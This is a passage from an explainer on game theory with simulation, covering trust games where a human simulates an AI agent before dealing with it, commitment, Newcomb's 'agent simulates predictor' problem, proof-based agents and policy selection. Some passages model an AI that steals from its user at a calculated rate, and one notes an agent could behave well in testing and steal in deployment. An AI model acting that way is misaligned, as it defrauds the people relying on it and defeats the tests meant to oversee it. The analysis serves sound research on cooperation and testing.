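These are equal when 100d = 7, so the AI defects 7 percent of the time. Alice then gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. Without simulation, both would get nothing.

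Together, Alice and Bobble earn $8,750 less than the $50,000 they could have shared. About $5,800 of the shortfall goes to the programmer, and the other $2,900 or so is profit they lose when Alice catches the AI and walks away. Alice bears the whole shortfall, because Bobble averages as much as it would from dealing honestly with a client who always trusted it.

Simulation makes this outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. If Alice expects the AI to defect at least 72 percent of the time, she has at most a 28 percent chance of finding a deal worth 25. That chance is worth no more than the 7 she would pay to simulate the AI, so she can walk out without simulating it. Bobble then gains nothing by making the AI more honest, and neither player has a reason to change.

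### What is a look worth?

The value of information of simulating is the average payoff the reader would get if it could see the other player's action for free before choosing, minus the best average payoff it could get without seeing it. If the read party takes action b with probability p(b), and u(a, b) is the reader's payoff from answering b with a, then

value of information = Σ p(b) × max u(a, b) − max Σ p(b) × u(a, b)

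where each sum runs over the read party's actions and each maximum is over the reader's. The reader chooses a separate answer to each b in the first term, but a single answer to all of them in the second.

When the AI defects 7 percent of the time, a free look would let Alice take every honest deal and avoid every theft, for an average of 0.93 × 25 = 23.25. Without looking, her best option is to trust the AI, which averages 16.25. The difference is 7, exactly what the programmer charges for a look.

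If Alice simulates the AI only some of the time, the value of the information she gains must equal the cost of simulating, c, since she would always simulate if it were higher and never if it were lower. The AI brings this about by sometimes defecting, because otherwise Alice would have nothing to discover.

This has an odd consequence for the price of simulation. The same calculation at other prices gives the following results, in thousands of dollars.

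| Cost of simulating | AI defects | Alice simulates | Alice gains | Bobble gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% of the time | 5/6 of the time | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% of the time | 5/6 of the time | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% of the time | 5/6 of the time | 6.25 | 25 |
| More than 20 | At least 20% of the time | Never | 0 | 0 |

Cheaper simulation makes the AI, Bobble, more honest, but Alice doesn't simulate any more often, because her rate depends on how tempted Bobble is to steal. If theft paid 250 instead of 150, she would simulate 90 percent of the time, whether the programmer charged $1,000 or $7,000.

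Kovařík and colleagues prove that something similar happens in every game of this kind. The possible costs divide into a finite number of ranges. When the cost changes within a range, the reader's probabilities can stay the same in equilibrium while the read party's probabilities change in proportion to the change in cost. Behaviour can jump between ranges, as it does here when the cost passes 20.

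### When a free look hurts the reader

A free look can do harm even though the reader can always decline it. An example is the small game with Up, Down, Left and Right, which Kovařík and colleagues call the commitment game. Here it is with the extra action.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Simulate | 2 − c, 1 | 1 − c, 2 |

Without simulation, the players choose Down and Left, and the row player gets 2. If simulation is free, there is a second equilibrium outcome, in which the column player chooses Right. The row player simulates at least half the time, otherwise plays Up, and gets 1. Switching to Down wouldn't help the row player, because Down earns nothing against Right. The column player doesn't switch to Left, because a row player who simulates would respond with Down.

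The original equilibrium still exists when simulation is free, but it is fragile. If there is any chance that the column player will choose Right by mistake, the row player does better by simulating than by playing Down, because simulating would catch the mistake. Once the row player simulates more than half the time, the column player prefers Right, and the outcome moves from (2, 1) to (1, 2).

If someone pays the row player to simulate, so that c is negative, the original equilibrium disappears. Simulating then gives the row player its best payoff against either column, plus the subsidy, so it always simulates. The column player therefore becomes a Stackelberg leader, as the simulated player does in any game where simulation is subsidised. In the trust game, this would help Alice, because Bobble's best choice as leader is to make the AI always cooperate.

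The original equilibrium is more robust when simulating slightly reduces the row player's payoff. If simulating subtracts 0.05, the row player won't simulate to guard against a 1 percent chance of a mistake. But the worse equilibrium still exists. If simulating subtracts 0.2, the row player can end up simulating half the time and playing Up the other half, while the column player chooses Right 90 percent of the time. The row player then gets 0.9 and the column player gets 2.

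### Who gains in other games?

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can help only the reader. In the earlier guessing game, suppose the reader bets a dollar on guessing the other player's number, which runs from 1 to 10. Without simulation, the reader loses 80 cents a game on average. With it, the reader wins a dollar every time, minus the cost of simulating. Simulation is therefore worth $1.80 a game, and the reader buys it every time if it costs less.

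Both players gain from simulation in what Kovařík and colleagues call generalised trust games, where both would do strictly better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the read party could bind itself to one action in advance. Apart from some special cases involving ties, if simulation reduces the reader's payoff by a small enough amount, such a game has an equilibrium that uses simulation and is better for both players than every equilibrium without it. The reasoning is the same as for Alice and Bobble. The read party mostly takes the action it would have bound itself to, and departs from it just often enough to make simulation worthwhile. As the reduction in the reader's payoff approaches zero, so does the frequency of these departures.

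Simulation can also solve coordination problems. If two friends want to meet in Paris but cannot agree on a café, they may end up at one that neither likes much, because each expects to find the other there. If the first friend is sure to predict where the second will go, the second can go to the café they like best and expect the first to come.

One-way access can leave both players worse off if their cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose Alice proposes a joint business to Bob that would earn each of them 100. Bob would keep his share in an account protected by a four-letter password. If Alice guesses the password, she gets 200 and Bob gets −10, but if she guesses wrong she goes to jail, which is worth −999 to her. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation she leaves the account alone and the business goes ahead. If she can simulate Bob to predict his password at a cost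 of less than 100, she will steal his money. Bob expects this and turns her down, so both get nothing.

In some games, a moderate price for simulation is best for both players. Suppose that after Alice agrees to deal with Bob, he can choose either a joint business or a rigged guessing game, in which she almost certainly loses 150 unless she can foresee the number he has picked. If she can't simulate him, he will choose the guessing game, so she walks out. If simulation is free, she will use it to steal his savings, so he walks out. At a price of 101, simulating is worthwhile if it wins her the guessing game, turning a loss of 150 into a gain of 150, but not if it only lets her rob the joint business, which would gain her another 100. Bob then chooses the guessing game only about one time in 200, and Alice averages 98.75. She still simulates occasionally and robs him when she finds that he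 has chosen the joint business, but he comes out ahead on average.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that deciding whether simulation helps in an arbitrary game is co-NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is quick for every large game. If the game's payoffs follow no special pattern, however, an analyst can quickly find every equilibrium that arises when simulating reduces the simulator's payoff only slightly.

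### What if the reader cannot foresee random choices?

Everything so far assumes that the reader can foresee the outcome of the other player's random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and lets the reader learn only the probability of each action. Against a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability, a reader that could foresee each choice would win every game, but a reader that knows only the probabilities gains no advantage.

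Their trust game has slightly different numbers. Bob's robot asks Alice for $100,000 to invest, promising a profit of $40,000 that they will split, and simulating the robot costs her $2,000. If Alice could foresee the robot's exact action, it would steal only 2 percent of the time and she would gain $17,600 on average. If she can learn only the probabilities, the arrangement falls apart:

1. Bob considers a robot that always cooperates. One that cooperates 99 percent of the time would serve him better, because Alice would still trust it after simulating it.
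2. He can lower the figure further by the same reasoning. At 85 percent, trusting the robot earns Alice 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 100 = 2, which just covers her fee.
3. He can go lower still, because once Alice has simulated the robot she cannot get the fee back. She will accept any robot that cooperates at least 83.3 percent of the time, which is the point where trusting it is worth nothing.
4. Alice foresees this and doesn't pay to simulate. The robot then has no reason to cooperate, and she walks out.

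The robot in this game acts after Alice has handed over the money or kept it. The 2025 results show that when the read party sees the reader's move before acting, this kind of simulation can never produce an equilibrium better for both players. The proof assumes that the read party never chooses a response if another would be better for both players. The read party can always hold the reader to the payoff the reader could have guaranteed itself anyway, so the reader gains nothing that would make the simulation worthwhile.

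Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust the robot partially without the robot being able to tell. For example, she might register the business somewhere with higher taxes and safer banks. She and Bob would then each get 10 if the robot cooperated, and a theft would move only 25 from her to him. Bob now has to make the robot honest enough for Alice to prefer full trust to partial trust, which means it must cooperate at least 75/85 of the time, or about 88.2 percent. Full trust is then worth about 5.9 to her, which more than covers her fee.

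In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually submits the 88.2 percent robot, but 8 percent of the time he submits one that always steals. Alice simulates the robot about 31 percent of the time and otherwise trusts it partially. On average, she gains about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200. Bob's average is not far below the $20,000 he would get from an honest deal with full trust, but Alice gets much less than she would if she could foresee the robot's exact choices.

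Unpredictable randomness is sometimes better for both players. In the password example, Bob can have a machine generate the password at random. Even if Alice knows everything about how the machine works, she can't guess what it will produce, so the joint business can go ahead. Learning only the probabilities can also help when the players must both agree on a project and trust each other to carry it out.

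Alice might also run the robot several times to see whether it steals. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) studies problems of this kind, in which a tester deploys an agent only if it behaves well in every test. Suppose Bob's robot cannot tell a test from the real thing, so it steals with the same probability x in every run. If Alice runs n tests, Bob's average payoff is (1 − x)^n × (20 + 80x). With one test, he does best with a robot that steals 37.5 percent of the time. With three tests, the figure falls to about 6 percent, and with four or more it is zero.

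This calculation treats Alice's testing rule as fixed, so it leaves out her temptation to save money by skipping tests once the robot has become honest. The tests also have to resemble the real job. If there are several possible situations, the robot may behave well in one to get through testing and steal in another.

### What is commitment worth to the read party?

A read party whose probabilities are visible to the reader can act as a leader and commit to a mixed strategy, choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) found in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that committing never disadvantages the leader in two-player games. The payoffs a leader can get in equilibrium are at least as high as those it can get when both players choose at once, even if a mediator could privately recommend an action to each. Most of their conclusions do not hold with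 three or more players.

Committing to a single action is riskier than committing to a random mix of actions. If a rock-paper-scissors player must announce "rock" before every game, the opponent can win every time by playing paper. Announcing a plan to choose each move with probability one-third does the player no harm, because the opponent still can't predict the next move.

In the commitment game, the column player can get more by randomising than by always choosing Right. The row player answers with Up as long as the probability of Left is no more than one-third. At exactly one-third, the column player averages 2⅓ and the row player gets only ⅔. The column player would get 2 from always choosing Right, and 1 if neither player could see the other's strategy.

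This ideal commitment leaves no room for error. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) points out that it is optimal if the row player is certain that the column player has committed and knows the exact probabilities. Suppose instead that the row player estimates them from 30 past choices. If the true probability of Left is one-third, the row player will see more than 10 Lefts about 42 percent of the time and wrongly answer with Down. The column player's average then falls to about 1.5, less than it could get by always choosing Right. If it chooses Left only 20 percent of the time, such mistakes become rare and it averages about 2.15.

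*Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) found that a first mover loses the advantage of committing to one action if there is any noise in what the second mover sees. Suppose the row player is sure that the column player will choose Right. If the row player then gets a signal of Left, it will treat the signal as an error and play Up anyway. The column player can therefore switch to Left and get 3, so the row player had no good reason to be sure of Right.

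Slightly reducing the follower's payoff whenever it looks can have the same effect, because the follower won't look if it already knows what the leader will do. *The Fragility of Commitment* found that in many standard games, including some in which firms compete over how much to produce, the leader then gets no more than if its action were invisible. The advantage returns if players sometimes make mistakes, because the follower then has a reason to look. It can also survive if the leader deliberately randomises. In the commitment game, when looking reduces the follower's payoff by 0.2, the column player still gets 2, but only because it chooses Left often enough to make looking worthwhile.

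Leaders often have only partial control over what they commit to or what others can see. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies leaders who can rule out some of their actions but cannot always commit to a single one. Such a leader can get less than its worst payoff from choosing at the same time as the other player. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) considers cases where some of the leader's actions look alike to the follower. In simulated games, letting the follower distinguish a few of these actions gave the leader most of the benefit of full visibility, but in some specially constructed games a small loss of visibility greatly reduced the leader's payoff.

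### What does the model assume?

The basic model assumes that simulation is perfectly reliable, covers everything relevant about the read party, and works in only one direction. It also treats the cost as fixed, but in practice the read party can often change it. Bob might make his robot's code hard to follow if he plans to cheat, or document it clearly if he wants Alice's business. He could also pay her to inspect it, but Kovařík and colleagues doubt this would bring the true cost down to zero, because she would be tempted to inspect carelessly and keep some of the money. If they are right, a read party will rarely become a leader as securely as the results for subsidised simulation suggest.

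The most important assumption is that a reader who simulates always plays a best response to what it sees. Kovařík and colleagues adopt it to exclude threats that the reader would not want to carry out, and acknowledge that it limits where their results apply. Because of this assumption, the column player can safely choose Right in the commitment game. If the row player could convincingly threaten to answer Right with Down, which would leave both with nothing, the column player would choose Left and the row player would keep its 2. Bob can reduce his robot's honesty from 100 percent to 83.3 percent for the same reason. If he knew that Alice would reject any robot that ever stole, he would do better to submit one that never did, and she would make a profit of $18,000 after paying $2,000 for the inspection.

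## What should an agent do if it can simulate its own predictor?

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor reads the person who is choosing. The computer scientist Gary Drescher asked what happens if that person can also read the predictor. Vladimir Slepnev formalized the question as a problem about two programs and published it in 2011 in *Example decision theory problem*, under the name "agent simulates predictor".

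As usual, the transparent box holds $1,000 and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The predictor is a small program that can't run the agent, because the agent is far too large. It has to reason from general facts about the agent, such as how it makes decisions and how much computing power it has. The agent, however, can run the predictor's entire program before choosing, and so find out whether the opaque box is full.

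### How the agent ends up with $1,000

1. The agent runs the predictor's program and learns what is in the opaque box.
2. If the box is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and taking one yields $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 and taking one yields nothing. The agent takes both in either case.
3. The predictor can't repeat the agent's long calculations, but steps 1 and 2 are short enough for it to follow. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes.
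4. It leaves the opaque box empty. The agent sees this in its simulation, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

The predictor was right, and the agent took the better option given what it knew. But an agent too weak to simulate the predictor could have received $1,000,000, as long as the predictor could tell that it would take only one box.

The agent's size doesn't protect it from being predicted. Simulating the agent would take at least as many steps as the agent uses, but this predictor only has to know that the agent will do the same thing whatever its simulation of the predictor shows.

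The number game has the same structure. The human writes 9 because she knows the AI will find out her number and settle for $1. A reply to Chris Leong's *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* describes Drescher's problem as a distillation of that game. (The writer of the reply also claims to have invented the number game, which Soares and Fallenstein credited to Slepnev.)

The predictor reaches its answer by reasoning about the particular agent it faces, and would fill the box for an agent that it could prove would take only one box. This answers the objection that the predictor ignores the agent's choice and is no different from a rock with "two boxes" painted on it. No decision theory could do better than $1,000 against such a rock, because it would carry the same words for every agent.

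One common argument for taking only one box doesn't apply, though. If a predictor works by simulating people, a person facing the boxes may be a simulated copy whose choice determines what goes into the real box. This predictor never runs the agent, so the agent can't be such a copy.

### An agent that searches for proofs

Slepnev and others studied the problem exactly, using an agent that decides by proving theorems about itself. The agent follows Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, so it picks the rule that looks best from its standpoint before it observed anything, and follows that rule whatever it observes.

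In the proof-based version, the agent has the code of the whole situation, including the predictor's code and its own. Let A be its action, with 1 for one box and 2 for both, and let U be the money it receives. It starts with the best outcome and works down:

1. Look for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, such as a proof of "if A = 2, then U = 1,001,000".
2. If there is none, look for a proof that an action leads to $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0.
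3. Take the action named in the first such proof. If the whole search fails, take both boxes.

This works well in the ordinary Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent. The code then fills the box whenever A is 1, so "if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000" and "if A = 2, then U = 1,000" both have short proofs, and the agent takes one box.

Choosing a rule without using observations fails when the agent can simulate a weaker predictor. The predictor's output is a mathematical fact, so the agent can prove it without observing anything, and the agent still acts on what it has proved. If it has proved that the box is full, it will also have proved that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000.

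Agents of this kind also have to avoid misleading proofs. In logic, "if A = 1, then U = 0" is true whenever A is not 1. Suppose an agent compares the first statement it proves about each action, and these are "if A = 1, then U = 0" and "if A = 2, then U = 1,000". It will choose A = 2 and take both boxes, which makes the statement about A = 1 true. Vladimir Nesov calls such statements spurious in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012).

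Nesov's remedy relies on the same trick that program D used to defeat forecaster F. For a fixed number of steps, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action. A sound proof system can't prove a statement that the agent would then make false, so the agent cannot learn its own decision during those steps.

This also keeps out spurious statements. Together, "if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000" and "if A = 1, then U = 0" imply that A is not 1. If each has a proof of length L or less, the proof that A is not 1 is only slightly longer than 2L, so the agent has to guard against proofs up to that length. A commenter pointed out that L might grow with the guard, because the guard is part of the agent's code, and Nesov agreed that it might.

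The problem is hard because the agent must consider what would happen if it took an action that its own code may rule out. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems of agents that must reason about themselves as part of the world they act on.

### Why the axioms matter

The proofs an agent can find depend on its axioms. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms about the whole numbers. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is strong enough for almost all of ordinary mathematics. ZFC can prove that PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true, but PA cannot prove this about ZFC. An agent that reasons in ZFC can therefore trust the conclusions of a predictor that reasons in PA.

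In the two versions of the problem below, one party has the stronger axioms and the other can search through more proofs.

| Agent | Predictor | Agent takes | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, proofs up to a fixed length | PA, proofs of any length | One box | $1,000,000 |
| PA, proofs of any length | ZFC, proofs up to a fixed length | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first version, the predictor searches PA until it finds a proof that the agent takes one box or a proof that it takes both. The agent's search has a limit, so the agent always stops and chooses. PA can prove what any program that stops will do by listing its steps, so the predictor always reaches an answer. ZFC proves that this answer is true. These two facts give the agent a short proof that the box is full if it takes one box and empty if it takes both.

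The agent first looks for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000. If it found a proof that taking both boxes does, it would take both, and ZFC could prove that it had. But ZFC also proves that the box is empty when the agent takes both, so ZFC would be inconsistent. Assuming ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no such proof and moves on to $1,000,000. It finds a proof that taking one box yields that amount, so it takes one box.

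In the second version, the predictor can work out in ZFC what the agent will do in each of two cases:

- If the predictor fills the box, the agent can prove this in PA by running the predictor. It then proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, so it takes both.
- If the predictor leaves the box empty, the agent can prove that too. It finds no proof that it can get $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, but it does find one that taking both boxes leads to $1,000, so it takes both.

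The agent takes both boxes in either case. The predictor can prove this quickly, and leaves the box empty.

The agent with the unlimited search can compute the prediction, but it gets a thousandth of what the limited agent gets. The limited agent trusts the predictor, so it knows how the prediction depends on its choice, which is more useful than knowing the prediction itself. An agent reasoning in PA can verify that the box is empty, but it can't prove that a predictor using ZFC would have been right about an agent that took one box. One could argue that the PA agent is right to take both boxes, since it has no proof that the predictor is reliable.

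An agent whose axioms are stronger than the predictor's can trust the predictor and still do badly if it has time to finish the simulation. It still looks for a way to get $1,001,000 first. If the box were full, the agent could prove it by running the simulation, and would then take both boxes. A sound predictor that fills the box only when it finds a proof of one-boxing can therefore never fill it for this agent. The limited agent does well partly because it has to decide before it can find out the prediction.

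*Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, gets the same two results without limiting the length of proofs. It gives both parties oracles, imaginary devices that instantly solve problems no program can solve in general, such as determining whether any given program will stop. The party with the weaker axioms gets the more powerful oracle. That party reasons in PA plus every true statement of the form "all whole numbers pass this test", where a program can always finish the test. ZFC can still prove that this larger system is sound. The agent takes one box if it is the party with ZFC, and both if the predictor is. The results therefore don't depend on where a proof search cuts off, although no real machine has an oracle.

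### Is it right to take both boxes?

Many philosophers who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem would also take both if they could simulate the predictor. An agent that has simulated the predictor is in much the same position as a person facing two transparent boxes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that taking both transparent boxes is the rational choice, although he accepts that people who take only one usually end up richer.

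Schwarz was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who favour taking one box because they think a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent.

Part of the disagreement is about when the choice happens. An agent that has already found the box empty gains nothing by leaving $1,000 behind. But a programmer who writes the agent before any predictor has examined its code can earn $999,000 more by making it take one box. If the predictor is sound and can follow the code, this agent never finds the box empty, and the programmer gives up only the $1,000 the agent could have taken along with the full box.

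### Is the problem fair?

No decision theory can do well in every situation, because someone could always set up a problem that punishes agents for using it. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to exclude such problems as unfair while keeping Newcomb's. They argued that Newcomb's problem is fair because the prediction depends only on what the agent decides, not on how it decides.

Leong argues that Drescher's problem fails this test. Two agents that both take one box may get different amounts if the predictor can follow only one agent's reasoning, so how an agent decides affects its payoff. Another contributor to the same discussion had defined three broad classes of fair problem and found that this one fit none of them.

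Other contributors saw little point in calling the problem unfair. One said that a problem is fair if it captures part of a real one, as this one captures part of bargaining. They also doubted that it was impossible to solve, and thought a definition of fairness shouldn't be an excuse for leaving it unsolved. Leong's first intuition was that a theory that did well on this problem would do badly on others. But if different theories suit different kinds of problem, an agent could first identify the problem and then use the right theory.

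Another reply is to consider a long series of these problems, in which the predictor learns from earlier rounds. If the agent consistently takes one box, the predictor will eventually expect it to, whatever the agent's code looks like. The agent's payoff then depends only on its behaviour, so the problem meets the original standard.

That standard has a problem too. Diffractor's *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes an "evil" problem in which an agent must pick one of two boxes. The predictor works out which box your decision theory would choose and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is shiny, and owning it is worth $10 to you. You know that whichever box you pick will be empty, so you take the shiny one. People with other theories can follow your reasoning, take the plain box and get $1,000. Everyone who picks the same box gets the same payoff, so the problem passes Yudkowsky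 and Soares's fairness test, even though it singles out one theory.

This seems a better example of an unfair problem than Drescher's, where the predictor isn't designed to punish any particular decision theory. A large agent can do well in Drescher's problem if it makes its decision in a way that a small predictor can follow.

### Choosing a policy before the simulation

A policy fixes in advance what an agent will do for each thing it might observe. An agent that can simulate the predictor has four simple policies. The table shows what the agent earns with each if the predictor can follow the policy and fills the box only when it can prove that the agent will take only one box.

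| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 |
| Take one | Take both | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Take both | Take one | Nothing |

The third policy makes either prediction come true, so the result depends on how the predictor searches for proofs. The fourth makes either prediction false, so the predictor cannot prove that the agent will take one box. It therefore leaves that box empty, and the agent takes only the empty box.

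Policy selection means choosing the best policy before simulating the predictor and then keeping to it. An agent that does this takes one box even after its simulation has shown that the box is full. The proof-searching agent never chooses a policy this way, because it has no instruction to decide before it has worked out the prediction.

Nesov suggested one way to add this. The predictor tries to prove that the agent will take one box, and assumes it will take both if no proof is found. The agent spends a small number of steps trying to prove that the predictor expects one box, and takes both if it succeeds. A sound predictor expects one box only if the agent will take one, so the agent can't find that proof in time. But it may still be able to prove that if it takes one box, the predictor will have expected this. It can then decide early, with little enough computation for the predictor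 to follow.

Wei Dai objected that an agent that goes through all proofs up to some length must eventually find the one that consists of running the predictor. Nesov answered that the agent would decide long before reaching that proof. Dai also asked how the agent could tell which parts of the world it should avoid predicting. Nesov replied that his proposal was not a complete decision procedure, and that one of its open problems was to prove that both programs settle on one box.

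In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Abram Demski worked out a more general version using a logical inductor, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. It works like a betting market, and its probabilities improve the longer it runs. Suppose the agent can run the market for a million steps and the predictor for a thousand. One early stopping point Demski mentions is the logarithm of the agent's full time, or about 20 steps here.

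1. After 20 steps, the agent does not yet know what the predictor will do. It estimates the payoff of each policy and chooses to take one box.
2. The predictor has enough time to repeat those 20 steps. It sees which policy the agent has chosen and fills the box.
3. The agent runs the market for the rest of its million steps and learns exactly what the predictor did. It takes one box anyway, as its policy requires.

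The numbers only illustrate the order of events. Demski's results concern what the agent learns to do as it gets more time, and 20 steps would be too few for it to form sensible beliefs. The agent also occasionally picks a policy at random to learn what each one earns.

The best policy depends on how the predictor fills the box. If the predictor fills it whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95 percent, the agent can take one box just over 95 percent of the time and average about $1,000,050. If the amount in the box is proportional to that probability, the agent does best by taking one box every time.

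Deciding early also lets the agent use its simulation for other things. If someone offered it $500 for a correct report of the prediction, it could first decide to take one box, then simulate the predictor, collect the $500 and still find the box full.

### How early should the agent choose?

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because someone has to choose the stopping point carefully. If the agent picks its policy too late, it will already know the prediction and will take both boxes. If it picks too early, its beliefs will be too poor for it to pick a sensible policy. The method offers no general way to find a point in between.

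There may be no right moment for an agent to choose its policy. Demski gives the example of a creator who will run an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. If it starts by reasoning that it exists, it has no reason to plant them. It must choose its policy before it can infer that it exists, which is impossible if it already knows this from its starting axioms or its senses.

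In a later comment on Demski's post, Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could use an even earlier stage of the market to decide how to choose the policy. Martín Soto replied that extra stages give more protection from learning too much, but leave more of the decision to a stage that knows very little. Soto thinks nobody can solve the problem in full generality, because to know which information to ignore, an agent would need either to have already thought about all of it or to have started with lucky beliefs. Demski suggested relying on human intuitions about what an agent should ignore.

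Choosing earlier doesn't fix every failure. In a problem called Troll Bridge, an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for staying where it is. A troll destroys the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, only if the agent crosses as one of its random experiments. It should therefore cross on purpose. Demski sketches an argument that it will learn not to:

1. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to 0. It would then cross only as an experiment, and the troll would destroy the bridge, so crossing would indeed lead to 0.
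2. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if "crossing leads to 0" is provable, it is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing leads to 0, and stays where it is.

A slower-growing stopping point only means the agent finds this proof later. Paul Christiano doubted that the argument works, and Demski agreed that someone should check it more thoroughly.

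Later writing is less optimistic about updateless agents in general. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* grants that an agent should be updateless if it only wants to do as well as possible by its initial beliefs. But such agents may do worse on average in complex environments, because they can stay stuck with bad initial beliefs and fail to coordinate with one another. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski argues that updateless decision theory doesn't give agents the tools to coordinate. Drescher's predictor is easier to deal with than another agent because it has no aims of its own and only reports what it can prove.

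### Can an agent learn to take one box?

An agent that faces the problem repeatedly might learn what to do from its results, but the simplest method that uses a logical inductor wrongly learns to take both boxes. It estimates the payoff of each action partly from rare random experiments, which the weak predictor can't foresee. The contents of the box don't change when the agent experiments, so taking both always appears to earn $1,000 more. As the agent takes both boxes more often, the predictor comes to expect it, and the agent ends up with $1,000 a round.

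Asymptotic decision theory avoids this by comparing whole strategies. The agent has a list of possible descriptions of the world, each with a slot for a strategy. It puts its own strategy in the slot and rejects descriptions whose results don't match what actually happens. From those that remain, it picks the one in which some strategy earns the highest payoff, and follows that strategy. In the true description of Drescher's problem, the strategy in the slot also determines the prediction. Putting in "always take one box" therefore yields $1,000,000, and an agent that learns to use this description will take one box.

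Diffractor acknowledges several limits of the theory. The list of descriptions has to be finite because the agent is optimistic. If a button gave it an electric shock every time, an infinite list would always contain another description in which the shocks stop after the next press, so the agent would keep pressing. The theory also treats each choice separately, so the agent can't plan a sequence of choices. An earlier paper stated a theorem that the agent would do at least as well as every strategy it considers, but Diffractor found a counterexample and could neither prove nor disprove a weaker replacement.

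Another approach, Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, lets an agent use hypotheses that describe only part of its environment and plan for the worst case in the rest. This suits an agent too large to contain a full model of itself. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, Kosoy said that it "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this type, including Newcomb's problem.

Such an agent might learn the partial rule "if I avoid long calculations and take one box, the box will be full", which guarantees it $1,000,000. It could also learn exactly how the predictor responds to each state the agent might be in. But if it still didn't know which state it would be in, it could count on only $1,000, by taking both boxes. The first rule guarantees more money, so the agent would follow it.

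Learning helps only if the agent cares enough about later rounds. Suppose a very simple predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice. Taking one box now loses $1,000 but ensures that the box is full next time, so it is worthwhile if the agent values a dollar in the next round at more than a thousandth of a dollar now. If the agent knows a round is the last, it has no later round to gain from and takes both boxes. A predictor that can foresee this will leave the box empty in the last round, whatever the agent did in the round before. The agent then has no reason to take one box in that earlier round either, and the same reasoning applies to every round back to the first.

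## Can the stronger agent gain by refusing to look?

In the number game, an AI that can predict the human's number ends up with $1, because she writes 9 and the AI takes what is left. One might object that knowledge can't hurt the AI, since it can always ignore the prediction and write 5, as it might have done without knowing she would write 9.

The objection fails because her number depends on the AI. She writes 9 only because she expects the AI to look and then write whatever pays it most. Once she has written 9, ignoring it would cost the AI a dollar. The harm comes from what she knows about the AI, so the AI can avoid it only by changing what she expects before she writes.

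The AI could refuse to look. This is strategic ignorance, which means visibly choosing not to learn something because knowing it would worsen one's position. Or it could look but follow a fixed policy of refusing bad splits.

### Schelling's examples

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) imagined a culture in which nobody can go back on an offer made with the words "cross my heart". A buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house says "$16,000, cross my heart", and a seller who would rather take that than lose the sale has to accept. If only one of them can receive messages, the other has the advantage, because no offer can reach that person in time to stop them from committing.

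Schelling gave a similar example about two parachutists who land in different places and have to meet. If one has a radio that can send but not receive, he can announce where he is and say that he will wait there. The other can't argue, and has to do all the walking. Schelling also gave a small sample of people a version of this problem where one partner knew both positions and the other knew only their own. Most of the less informed partners stayed where they were, and nearly all of the better informed ones walked the whole way.

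Some of his cases are more ordinary. A wife wins an argument about where to have dinner by saying where she is going and hanging up. A firm hands the debts it is owed to a collection agency, partly so that it won't hear the debtors' pleas and threats. Soldiers facing a riot should avoid eye contact and not react to jeers, because a crowd has little reason to threaten people who clearly aren't listening. But if the crowd wrongly thinks the soldiers are listening, it may make a threat anyway and then feel obliged to carry it out, which harms everyone.

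### Refusing a bad split

Suppose the AI in the number game adopts a policy of writing 10 whenever the human writes more than 5, so that both get nothing. If the human writes 5 or less, the AI takes the rest. A human who knows about this policy and adapts to it will write 5. Other humans may write 9 because they haven't heard of the policy, don't believe it or are stubborn. The table shows what the AI gets.

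| AI's approach | Human who adapts | Human who always writes 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Look and give way | $1 | $1 |
| Look and refuse anything above 5 | $5 | $0 |
| Write 5 without looking | $5 | $0 |

If a share q of humans adapt, refusing earns the AI 5q dollars on average, while giving way always earns $1, so refusing is better if q is more than 1/5. The threshold would be higher in a game where giving way earned more. If it earned $4, q would have to be more than 4/5.

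The AI could also refuse only some of the time. If it gives way to a 9 with probability 55 percent, writing 9 earns the human $4.95 on average, slightly less than writing 5. The AI averages 55 cents from humans who always write 9, so this policy earns it more than always giving way if just over a tenth of humans switch to 5.

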